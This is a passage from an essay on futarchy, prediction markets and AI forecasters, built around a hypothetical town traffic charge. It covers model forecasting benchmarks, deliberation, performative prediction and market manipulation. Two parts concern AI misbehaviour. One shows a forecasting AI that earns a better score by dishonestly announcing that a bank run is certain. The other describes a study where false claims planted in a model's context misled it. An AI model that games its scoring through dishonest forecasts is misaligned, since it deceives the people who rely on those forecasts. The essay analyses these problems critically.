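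The condition about timing is easy to meet on the night of the final vote but hard months earlier, when forecasts are most useful because members can still add an exemption for shift workers or drop a bad idea. They could ask for a new forecast at each stage, but the early ones would depend on guesses about later amendments.

The condition that a decision be hard to reverse is the most awkward one, because part of the point of collective choice is that people can revise their decisions. If next month's council might repeal the charge, a forecast of the charge's effects depends partly on how likely repeal is. Making laws harder to repeal just so that their effects are easier to forecast would be a bad idea, but the council could ask for two forecasts, one that assumes the charge stays for two years and one that allows for repeal. The first would estimate what the charge does if the town keeps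 it, and the second would estimate what voting for it is likely to achieve.

FutureSearch admits that it didn't fix the pause example, and it doesn't claim to have a general solution. It judges its decision forecasts by the reasoning it has observed, and the track record it cites is the underlying forecaster's. It also sells the product, so independent evidence would be valuable.

To check whether an AI forecaster is drawing conclusions from the council's own choice, a council could ask it about something a traffic charge can't affect. If an employer will choose a site without regard to traffic charges, the forecaster should give the same chance of it coming with or without the charge. A forecaster that gives 90% with the charge and 10% without it is treating the council's choice as evidence about the employer.

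### Tests in simulated worlds

Nobody can fully score a causal forecast in the real world, because the town either adopts the charge or doesn't, and only one outcome can be observed. In 2017 IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournaments, proposed testing such forecasts on a computer game. Forecasters would read reports on the game and predict what would happen if something changed, and the organisers would run the game again with that change to find out.

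Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 24 language models in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran a simulated world up to a certain point, gave each model a written report on it, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed the simulation from that point up to 1,000 times with different random events. If something happened in 300 of 1,000 replays, its true probability was about 30%, so they could compare a forecast with that probability instead of with a single outcome.

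One test used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. The researchers asked the models for forecasts, revealed a fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But the size of the change was often wrong, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

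No model beat a baseline that ignored the revealed fact and used only how often similar things had happened in other games. The models' average squared error was 0.119, equivalent to being wrong by 34 percentage points on every question. The baseline's was 0.064, equivalent to 25 points. The models did badly in this game even without the extra fact, so the result isn't mainly evidence that they are especially weak at conditional questions. The result also concerns facts that accompany an outcome but may not cause it.

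The other test was closer to what the council needs. The researchers simulated epidemics in four regions of 5,000 people. The models had to predict how many people would be infected by day 40 or day 60 if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. The vaccine made infection 95% less likely at each exposure.

All 23 models the researchers scored on this test did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. This is encouraging, but the baseline was not hard to beat, since a vaccine that effective would greatly change the epidemic. More capable models generally did better. In a related test without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast that applied standard textbook epidemic equations to the same report. A health department would therefore still have reason to use its own epidemic model, perhaps with an AI to help run it.

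Lee and colleagues used each model's lowest reasoning setting, or a small limit on reasoning where they could set only a limit. For four models they could control neither. The results may therefore underestimate what the same systems can do with more reasoning and the ability to run calculations. On the other hand, the researchers stated explicitly that the vaccination would happen, so the models had no need to consider why someone had ordered it. The test measures whether the models can predict the effect of an intervention, but not whether they would avoid the mistake in the pause example.

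### Predicting the effects of real policies

He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four language models on 40 real policies whose effects economists and social scientists had already measured. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five sets of instructions, for a total of 8,000 answers, of which 79.6% were correct. The models got 98.7% right on yes-or-no questions and 69.3% on questions about whether something had increased, decreased or stayed about the same.

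Accuracy varied widely with the model and the instructions it was given. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the older GPT-4.1. On the harder questions, asking a model to reason step by step raised accuracy from 72% to 93%, although this helped less when the true effect was surprising. Telling it that it was an experienced econometrician lowered accuracy to 53%.

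One of the hardest cases resembles the car charge. When some daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for. The models were right about this only 39% of the time. In a town that had relied on drivers' consideration for their neighbours, drivers might likewise see a £5 charge as permission to drive.

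He also told the models, falsely, that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. Accuracy on the harder questions fell to 34%, about what guessing among three answers would give. A consultant who wanted to stop the charge might therefore influence the AI forecaster by putting a false claim in the council's file. Supplying plenty of context protects against decision selection bias, but it also gives people more opportunities to mislead the forecaster. Before relying on the forecast, the council should check who wrote the documents and ask for the forecast again without the disputed ones.

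The 40 studies were well known, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. He found no sign that they did better on the most cited ones, which suggests that they weren't only remembering answers. Even so, a good result on published studies is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of a new policy. The test also covered only the direction of an effect, but the council needs to know its size. Traffic cuts of 1% and 15% would count the same in this test, but the shopkeepers and the night nurse might accept a charge only if it achieved the larger cut.

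## Whether voters can set goals and leave the means to forecasters

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how the £5 charge would affect traffic, air quality and shop takings couldn't choose for the town without knowing what the town wanted. Under futarchy, residents decide this in advance, in the welfare measure, and leave the rest to forecasters.

The idea has a basis in common sense. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) points out that people depend on doctors, mechanics and friends without knowing much about the reasons for their advice, and would be badly off if they couldn't. A patient who wants to climb stairs without pain doesn't choose the implant, but she can tell whether the operation worked because she named her goal beforehand. A fixed index lets a town judge a policy in the same way. If traders forecast 62 points and the town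 gets 55, nobody can claim afterwards that the charge was meant to serve a different goal, such as civic pride.

### Christiano's division of labour

Christiano worked out a democratic version of this arrangement in 2012. As Prijić-Samaržija (2015) explains in *The Division of epistemic labor in democracy*, citizens choose society's aims and judge how well others pursue them, while experts develop the laws and policies. Citizens can't follow most of the experts' reasoning, so Christiano relies on four safeguards. Citizens can trust experts who share their political aims and outlook. Other people who understand part of an expert's field can catch mistakes or dishonesty. Experts from rival parties look for evidence that their opponents ignored. Experts who fail lose their reputations or posts.

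An AI forecaster has some of these safeguards. For $8 the council can get a second opinion from a rival system, and the traffic engineers can read the explanation that comes with each number. But residents can't rely on it to share their outlook. In a decision market, traders quickly lose money when they're wrong, but outsiders have little to check. *Deliberating with Prediction Markets*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that traders don't ordinarily explain their trades, and suggests markets in which they would.

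Prijić-Samaržija mostly agrees with Christiano but worries about blind deference. A resident who obeys a policy she doesn't understand, only because the procedure behind it is reliable, is disconnected from the decision. Prijić-Samaržija would require citizens to have evidence that the procedure deserves their trust, so that the experts' authority comes from the citizens' judgement. A public record of forecasts would help provide that evidence, though mostly for the kinds of question it covers.

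Christiano also leaves more to politics than Hanson does. In his model, parties, interest groups, newspapers and officials all argue about policy, and expert knowledge filters what they can reasonably propose. Councillors could not base the charge on a theory that drivers never notice prices, but they would still choose among the policies consistent with the evidence.

Christiano also answers Hanson's low opinion of voters. He points out that governments usually served groups better after they gained the vote. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that Black Southerners and many poor white people lost public resources, including money for schools, after states took the vote from Black citizens. Much of this money returned soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. This is good evidence that ordinary people can use political power to get what they need. It doesn't show that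 they need power over means, because the same voters might have given schools a large weight in a welfare measure, though they would first have needed a say in writing it.

### Aims that change with the price

People who like this division of labour often cite the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. But Dewey didn't think people could settle what they wanted before they looked at the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he discussed Charles Lamb's story of villagers who discovered roast pork when a house burned down with pigs inside, and who then burned down a house whenever they wanted more. Their method worked, but they were wrong to value the pork without considering what they lost to get it.

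The villagers should have included houses in their welfare measure, as a defender of futarchy would point out, but people often discover what they left out only when they see a particular plan.

Nobody in the town objects to quicker journeys, for example. Suppose 1,000 people drive in each morning and take 40 minutes. With the charge, 800 still drive and take 30 minutes, while 200 switch to a bus that takes an hour. The average drive is 10 minutes shorter, but the average journey is only 4 minutes shorter, because 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36. Residents who had voted for quicker journeys would have to decide which average they meant, and they might not have noticed the difference until somebody proposed the charge.

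Working out who is better off is even harder. Suppose that 500 of the remaining drivers would pay £8 for the ten minutes they save, so they gain £3 each after the £5 charge. The other 300, including the night nurse, have no bus at the right hour and would pay only £1, so they lose £4 each. Together the drivers gain £1,500 − £1,200 = £300 a day. But the nurse may value her time as highly as anyone and have less money. If a pound counts double for the 300, the total becomes a loss of £900. The answer also depends on who benefits from the £4,000 a day the council collects, and on how the index counts the people who moved to the bus.

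The philosopher Henry Richardson builds on Dewey in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002). Legislatures often give agencies vague aims, so officials who seem to be choosing means have to decide what the aims are. The American Clean Air Act, for instance, calls for air standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and officials have to decide what margin is adequate. Richardson wants the public to go on reasoning about ends while officials write the rules. Futarchy would resolve this vagueness earlier, because traders can't bet on an index until somebody has defined it exactly. The people who define the index would then make many of the choices that Richardson wants the public to discuss.

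### One number for everything

Suppose the town's index is the average of three scores out of 100. With the charge, traders expect 70 for air, 64 for journeys and 52 for shop takings, which gives 62. Without it they expect 50, 60 and 64, which gives 58, so the charge goes ahead. If takings instead count for a share w of the index, and air and journeys split the rest equally, the charge leads by 12(1 − w) − 12w = 12 − 24w points. It loses if takings count for more than half of the index, and the town can't use a forecast to decide whether they should count for that much.

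An equal vote on the weights isn't worth much to residents who can't tell what effects the weights will have. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) draws on earlier work by Christiano to argue that people have power only when they know which policies would promote their interests. Cheap AI forecasts would help people learn this, but they would also make it harder to keep aims and means separate. A shopkeeper could pay $8 to find out that a weight of 51% for takings would defeat the charge, and then campaign for 51%.

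She would have to accept the consequences elsewhere, since the same weights would also determine the price of parking and whether the market square closes to cars. This is an advantage of a fixed measure, and legislatures get some of it when they score bills by their effect on the deficit. But the early-shift workers could lose all of these decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy calls a group that always loses the vote a persistent minority, and notes that this can be oppressive even when the majority means well. On a council, the workers' representative might get the early bus by supporting somebody else's playground, but traders have no reason to make such a deal.

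Some policies are wrong even if they raise the index. Forcing rough sleepers out of the square might increase takings enough for the market to approve it. Hanson's suggestion of a large penalty for violating rights would stop this policy, but it treats violations as something to minimise. If each violation takes 20 points off the index, the market should approve one violation that prevents two others. The philosopher Robert Nozick criticised this reasoning in 1974 as a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought rights limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever it would achieve.

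The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry similarly distinguishes considerations that outweigh a democratic decision from those that remove its authority. If a majority voted for an unjust war, citizens might have some duty to respect the vote but a stronger duty to oppose the war. If a majority took the vote away from a minority, that decision might have no authority at all. A penalty in the index can represent only reasons that other reasons can outweigh.

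Once an index decides policy, people also have more reason to tamper with it. In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to lower the readings. Hanson's separate measuring agencies would offer some protection against tampering, but they would not stop policies that improve little beyond the readings, even when the readings are accurate. If the town has air sensors at three crossings, moving lorries from those crossings to a road past a school with no sensor would raise the index. A councillor who noticed this could vote against the plan, but a trader would make money by betting that the index would rise.

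A few organisations can almost capture everything their members want in one number. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, suggests that some blockchain organisations should arguably choose whatever maximises the market price of their tokens. That price can reflect anything buyers value, including a chance to participate. Members who dislike a decision can sell their tokens, whereas a town's residents have no shares in the town to sell. Futarchy is therefore easier to defend for an investment fund than for a council, and easier for a council timing its traffic lights than for one deciding who should pay to drive.

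### Talking and trading

These objections would be less serious for futarchy if public discussion usually made decisions worse. In *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets* (2012), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often leads groups to false conclusions. It can amplify individual errors. People talk about what everybody knows and neglect what only one of them knows, and like-minded people push one another toward extremes. People also follow earlier speakers, either because they think those speakers are well informed or because they don't want to look foolish.

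When councillors follow earlier speakers, the council can become more likely to be wrong. Suppose each of the nine councillors has private evidence about whether the charge will cut traffic, and each has a two-thirds chance of being right. If they vote secretly on their own evidence, the majority will be wrong about 14% of the time. If instead they speak in turn, suppose each follows the balance of the earlier statements and her own evidence, trusting her own evidence in a tie. As soon as one side is two statements ahead, every later speaker joins it. The council is then wrong about 20% of the time, even though everyone has behaved sensibly, because the later speakers' statements don't reveal their own evidence.

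Sunstein thinks prediction markets often do better because traders have strong incentives to get things right. Experiments only modestly support this. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) divided 227 students into 44 groups and asked them ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000. Some groups held ordinary meetings. Others used the nominal group technique, in which people write down estimates, discuss them and write new ones. The remaining groups exchanged anonymous written estimates and comments (the Delphi method) or traded in a play-money market.

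| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. On individual questions, markets did significantly worse than meetings three times and never did significantly better. None of the eight experts Graefe and Armstrong consulted beforehand, including Hanson, expected meetings to beat any of the other methods.

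The task didn't suit markets because the students all knew roughly the same things, and the meetings benefited from having no boss to silence anyone. A council has members with different knowledge and often a powerful leader, so a market might do better there. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* likewise reports that markets performed about as well as the alternatives overall, and seemed especially valuable when several members of a group had valid information.

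Another experiment had results more favorable to markets. *Talking Versus Trading*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes how 24 groups of four people forecast the results of a survey on five mobile phone designs, half by talking and half by trading. The traders' forecasts varied much less from group to group, with an average standard deviation of 3.2%, compared with 7.9% for the talkers. A council would still prefer forecasts that depended less on who was in the group, even though groups can agree closely and all be wrong.

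Participants in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment found markets the most difficult method and were least satisfied with them. They rated nominal groups best on nearly everything. A council could therefore avoid some of the problems Sunstein describes, and still hold discussions, by having members write down their estimates before and after they talk.

All these groups were trying to find a number that somebody could later check. Strnad distinguishes decisions like these, which have a correct answer, from those in which voters are at least partly trying to promote their preferences. Sunstein's argument is strong when the council wants to know how far traffic will fall, but much weaker when it wants to know whether the charge is fair to the nurse.

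### What discussion adds

Discussion can also help with facts in ways that adding up votes or bets can't. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *The epistemology of democracy* (2006), compares three accounts of how democracies learn. One is the Condorcet Jury Theorem, which shows that majority votes become more reliable as the number of voters grows, if the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Anderson prefers Dewey's account of democracy as a continuing experiment. It includes the different things people know, how discussion and voting affect each other, and feedback from elections and protests.

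One of her examples is community forestry in South Asia, where groups that excluded women lacked what women had learned from collecting firewood. In the town, a protest six months after the charge began could alert councillors to a harm they had not thought to include in the index. Under futarchy, the protest would affect policy only if it changed the index or traders' forecasts of it.

Hélène Landemore, in *Democratic Reason*, argues for combining inclusive deliberation with majority rule. She draws on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page that under certain conditions a varied group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals, because people who think differently get stuck in different places. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the use of this theorem in social science, and it is a weak basis for claims about real parliaments. Still,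 the process it describes is familiar. An engineer proposes the charge, the nurse says that no bus runs early enough for her, and a bus driver mentions that empty buses leave the depot at 5 a.m. and could carry passengers. Traders could have bet on that plan only after these three people had produced it by talking.

Deliberative polls offer some evidence on whether discussion changes what people want. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held eight of them, using a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers surveyed a random sample of customers, brought them together for a weekend to discuss briefing papers and question experts, then surveyed them again. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

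Some customers may have come to care more about clean power, and others may have learned that it was cheaper or more reliable than they thought. The question doesn't distinguish between these changes. Either way, a welfare measure based on what customers said on Friday they would pay would have given clean power less weight than one based on what they said on Sunday.

In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron's government roughly reversed futarchy's division of labour by setting a goal and asking 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose the means. The goal was to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. The citizens voted to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour but voted against a 28-hour working week. Macron then rejected the lower speed limit. Even with the goal fixed, people disagreed about which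 means were acceptable.

### AI that helps people deliberate

The technology that makes forecasts easy to produce can also help people talk to one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the one predicted to have the most support. Members then criticise it and the system revises it. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

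This is also forecasting, but the system predicts what people will say about a draft, and they can respond. It could still do harm if a statement hid the nurse's objection behind wording that everybody could accept.

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the city over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the population, proposed ideas or voted on them online, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped to sort the results. More than 2,000 ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them, but voters did not have to choose between ideas, which made it easier to agree.

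An AI forecaster could supply the missing prices during the meeting, so residents would learn about costs while still deciding what they wanted, as Dewey and Richardson recommend.

### Three ways to repair the measure

Hanson would let people amend the index when it gets a case wrong. Frequent amendments would answer part of Dewey's objection, but they would be awkward for traders. If bets last two years and the town revises the index every three months, eight versions will be in use at once, and the charge could pass on a version that residents have already abandoned. If residents could amend the index quickly enough to stop an unpopular policy, they would also regain control over means.

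The town could instead leave rights to the courts, as Hanson also suggests. That would protect the rough sleepers, but judges would have to decide whether residents have a right to drive into their own town for free, so some choices would return to politics only indirectly. The market would still settle most disputes about the charge, because a £5 fee can be unfair without violating anyone's rights.

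A more ambitious fix is to forecast what residents will think of a policy after they have lived with it. Fewer than 40% of Stockholm residents supported the city's congestion charge shortly before a trial began in January 2006. A narrow majority voted to keep it that September, and by 2011 support had risen to around 70%. With a good forecast of later approval, the city could have anticipated that many opponents would change their minds.

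A forecast that residents would come to approve of the charge would not have shown whether they were right to. People get used to bad policies as well as good ones, and a nurse who moves away because of the charge won't be there to answer the survey. Residents might also come to approve of whatever the council did. If 65% would be content after two years with the charge and 65% without it, the forecasts give the council no reason to prefer either.

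The town could ask for a harder forecast, of what a citizens' assembly would recommend after a weekend with the evidence. To check these forecasts, it would have to hold some real assemblies, perhaps for one decision in 20, chosen by lottery. The forecasters would have to predict the verdict of people who might change their aims as they talked. The other 19 decisions would follow the forecasts without residents having had those conversations.

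## How forecasts and bets change the outcomes they concern

If the council announces that 65% of residents will come to approve of the car charge, some may do so because of the announcement. The forecast would then be performative, meaning that its publication or use changes the outcome it is about. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example in 1948. A rumour spreads that a healthy bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because it can't turn its loans into cash in time. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a warning of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this reason.

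### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Suppose the town holds a referendum on the charge, and some residents follow what they expect their neighbours to do. If a forecaster publicly predicts that a share x of voters will back the charge, actual support is 0.2 + 0.6x. A forecast of 70% brings 62% support, and a forecast of 30% brings 38%. Only a forecast of 50%, which mathematicians call a fixed point, comes true, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

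At least one fixed point must exist if a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in support. Actual support can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so at some forecast from 0% to 100%, actual support must equal the forecast.

A forecaster who doesn't know how residents react could find the fixed point by trial and error. If she publishes 70%, polls residents, and keeps publishing each new poll result, her forecasts will go from 70% to 62%, 57.2% and 54.3%, approaching 50%. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied a similar process in machine learning, where developers retrain a system on data that its earlier predictions have influenced. They worked out the conditions under which retraining settles on predictions that match the outcomes they bring about.

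More than one possible forecast of the same vote can come true. Suppose the town's residents also like to be on the winning side. Support is 10% plus 0.6 times the forecast, with another 20 percentage points added if the forecast is 50% or more. A forecast of 25% would come true, and so would a forecast of 75%. The forecaster decides whether the charge passes by choosing between them. Residents who check her record will find that she was exactly right, and everyone will have voted freely. Véliz's view of prediction as power fits this case well, even though the forecaster hasn't lied.

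Perdomo proved that forecasters who choose their forecasts partly at random can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in how people react. But such predictions can be useless. Suppose that in one town a forecast of 50% support or more leads to 40% support, and a lower forecast leads to 60%. A forecaster who picks 49% or 51% with equal probability will match the average outcome but miss every actual outcome by 11 points.

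In the town with two fixed points, the forecaster could publish both, saying that support will be 25% if people expect the charge to fail and 75% if they expect it to pass. Residents would then know that the result depended on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also explores conditional forecasts as a way to predict correctly when people react to the forecast.

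### When honesty gets a worse score

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event. Suppose the forecaster now publishes a probability p that the charge will pass, and the true probability is then 0.2 + 0.6p. The only honest forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the worst of any forecast she could publish. If she publishes 100%, the charge has an 80% chance of passing and her expected score improves to 0.20. Publishing 0% also gives 0.20.

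*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never an honest one. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted to them. An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so 10% and 90% both score 0.09, and the score doesn't favor 10%, which would probably save the bank, over 90%.

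The AI would score even better by dishonestly announcing that a run was certain. The formula in the example then gives a 94.6% chance of a run and an expected score of 0.054.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that scoring rules can bring forecasts as close to honest as desired, provided that the forecasts have only a limited influence on events. But these rules are impractical because they might pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can offer the same guarantee. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that standard scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that does not do so in his model.

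Developers could instead train an AI to treat the outcome as fixed while it adjusts its forecast, then observe how the outcome has changed and repeat. This leads to an honest forecast, but the starting point determines which one. In the bank example, an AI that started just above 60% would end up at 90%, and one that started just below 60% at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that prediction markets come close to honest forecasts if each trader has little influence on the price, because no trader can gain much by steering the outcome. A single AI forecaster that everybody reads has more influence than any one of those traders.

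### Election forecasts and turnout

How much this matters depends on how strongly people react, which researchers have studied most closely for elections. News organisations used to report that a candidate had, say, 52% support in the polls, with a margin of error of four points. Many now report the same information as an 84% chance of winning, which can sound like a landslide.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested how people interpret election forecasts by showing 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race as a vote share, a probability of winning or both. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%. People who read that she had an 87% chance of winning, the equivalent probability, expected her to get 64.6%. Of those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, so some had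 confused the two measures.

Their second experiment was a game with 1,171 people. Each player started with $15, joined a team and played five rounds. Voting cost $1 and increased the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both of which the researchers had chosen at random.

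Players voted less often when the probability was further from 50%. A probability 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the first experiment showed people were underconfident. He had a point, because people who saw an 87% chance put the candidate's chance of winning at only 70% on average. But one reply in the statistician Andrew Gelman's *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) suggests that they could doubt the probability and still expect a landslide. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, said they had found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. One of Westwood's co-authors answered that questions about voting intentions can't detect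 much, because 93% of people in the first experiment said they would vote anyway. Gelman thought both teams had shown that probabilities make people expect larger victories, but he didn't know whether this could swing an election.

The game imposed a real cost on voting, but players had little information besides the numbers. In an actual election, people also hear from campaigns and may feel a duty to vote. Gerber and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed Americans different polls before the 2010 elections for governor. The polls changed how close people thought the race was, but not their decisions about whether to vote. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect on turnout.

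Forecasts may affect referendums differently. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, used daily records of postal votes in Geneva and found that turnout rose sharply just after the release of a poll showing a close race. Westwood and colleagues also cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. Exit polls leave much less doubt than forecasts, so this is probably close to the largest effect a forecast could have.

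These reactions are much weaker than those in the town with two fixed points. A forecast might change the result of a very close referendum, but the forecaster could rarely pick the winner.

Donors and party leaders may react more strongly than voters. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026), an essay from a company's research department, argues that betting odds give them a shared number to coordinate around. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the odds on Polymarket that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to 50% within a day. A donor who saw this could assume that other donors had seen it too. The essay also proposes an index of which price movements should influence people most. The debate raised Trump's price by 11 cents, but only 2 cents of the gain remained after four hours, while a similar rise after the assassination attempt in July lasted. This account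 is plausible, but the essay measures only prices and doesn't test whether donations followed them.

Market odds may also affect whether people accept a result. CNN now uses data from Kalshi in a regular segment called "The Odds", according to Fortune (2026). Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports a survey in which more than a third of likely American voters said they would trust an election less if its result went against the betting odds. An underdog with a 20% chance should win one time in five, so a healthy democracy will regularly produce results that these voters say they would trust less.

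### Moving a price

If people react to odds, someone may try to move the odds. In August 2026, a 21-year-old man circulated fake election polls. Observers suspected he wanted to manipulate prediction markets, but he called it a social experiment and denied trying to profit, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (2026).

Early laboratory work on market manipulation was reassuring. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran small markets in which they paid some traders extra if the price was high. The other traders knew that these traders would try to push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

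Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, later ran a harsher test. They gave one manipulator a third of all the money in a market with eight ordinary traders. The manipulator knew the true answer, and earned money only when people watching the market made bad predictions. The correlation between the average price and the price that all the traders' information would justify was 0.69 and 0.59 in two sessions without manipulators, and 0.02 in the one session with them. One session is little evidence, and the researchers designed it to favour the manipulators. But the car-park owner might also have more money than the other traders and care only about defeating the charge.

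Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested price manipulation on the site Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 markets to have their price pushed up by five percentage points, pushed down by five or left alone. The initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. One explanation is that traders treat the price as evidence of what other people know, so they adjust their own beliefs instead of correcting the price.

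These markets had an average of only 27 traders, which makes them a good guide to what might happen in a town. Suppose the owner pushes the price of charge contracts down from 62 cents to 57, and a quarter of the drop has reversed after a week. The price is then 58.25 cents, compared with 58 for no charge. The lead is too small to count as clear, so the charge fails.

Large markets are harder to move, but traders can still move them. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined 6,300 accounts on the betting site Intrade during the 2012 American presidential election. One trader made about a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks and lost more than $4 million, as PBS reported. In HuffPost's *One Trader Apparently Lost Millions Boosting Romney On Intrade*, the researchers pointed out that someone could move the market for less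 than a prime-time television advertisement costs. In a later version of their paper, they called the apparent manipulation "modestly successful" but also found that the market's forecasts were very accurate. Romney lost the election, though the trader may have changed what newspapers wrote about the race.

Most political markets are much smaller than that one. In August 2026, 87% of markets on American congressional races held less than $10,000, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026).

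Manipulators can do harm even when they fail. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers in an experiment made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation, because they stopped trusting prices that were still informative.

### Inside knowledge and changing the result

In 2026, a White House teleprompter operator made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on which words the president would say while scrolling those words onto the screen. Hanson wants insiders to trade because they make prices more accurate. Justin Wolfers, the economist who wrote *Prediction Markets* with Zitzewitz in 2004, disagrees in *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (2026), published in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. He warns that if traders suspect the person on the other side already knows the answer, they may stop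 trading, and the market may stop working.

Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1, and one buyer in five is an insider who already knows it will pay. A seller who asks 55 cents makes an average of 5 cents from each ordinary buyer but loses 45 cents to each insider, for an average loss of 5 cents per sale. She has to ask 60 cents to break even. Ordinary buyers who think the contract is worth 50 cents will then stay away, which leaves her with a larger share of insiders.

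Wolfers had argued for freeing prediction markets from unnecessary restrictions because he hoped they would provide useful information about things like elections and product safety. He still thinks they have predicted elections better than polls and pundits. But most of the money is bet on sports, so he now sees the exchanges as a way around sports betting laws, and he worries about gambling addiction. He doesn't claim to know the right policy.

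His argument about addiction hardly applies to a small market that a council runs to forecast traffic, but the one about insiders does. A council clerk who had seen an unpublished letter from the new employer could win money from the bus driver, who might then stop betting and keep what she knew about the morning queues to herself.

The teleprompter operator knew what the president was going to say, but a speechwriter who made the same bet could also change the speech. In the town, an engineer who had bet against the charge could retime the traffic lights to lengthen the queues. Retiming the lights would harm everyone on the road, whereas an attempt to move a price only distorts information.

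Gamblers can also try to change the record of an event after it has happened. In March 2026 the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. According to Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), people had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about Iranian strikes, and its rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. Gamblers who needed this missile to count as intercepted asked Fabian to change his story. One offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. Another gambler wrote that Fabian would cost them $900,000 and threatened to spend at least as much to "finish" him, but Fabian didn't change the report.

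Fabian had no part in the market, but his short article could determine who won. Whoever publishes the town's traffic count would be in the same position. Limits on the size of bets would help, and so would Hanson's proposal to have several agencies collect the figures separately.

### What an AI forecaster would change

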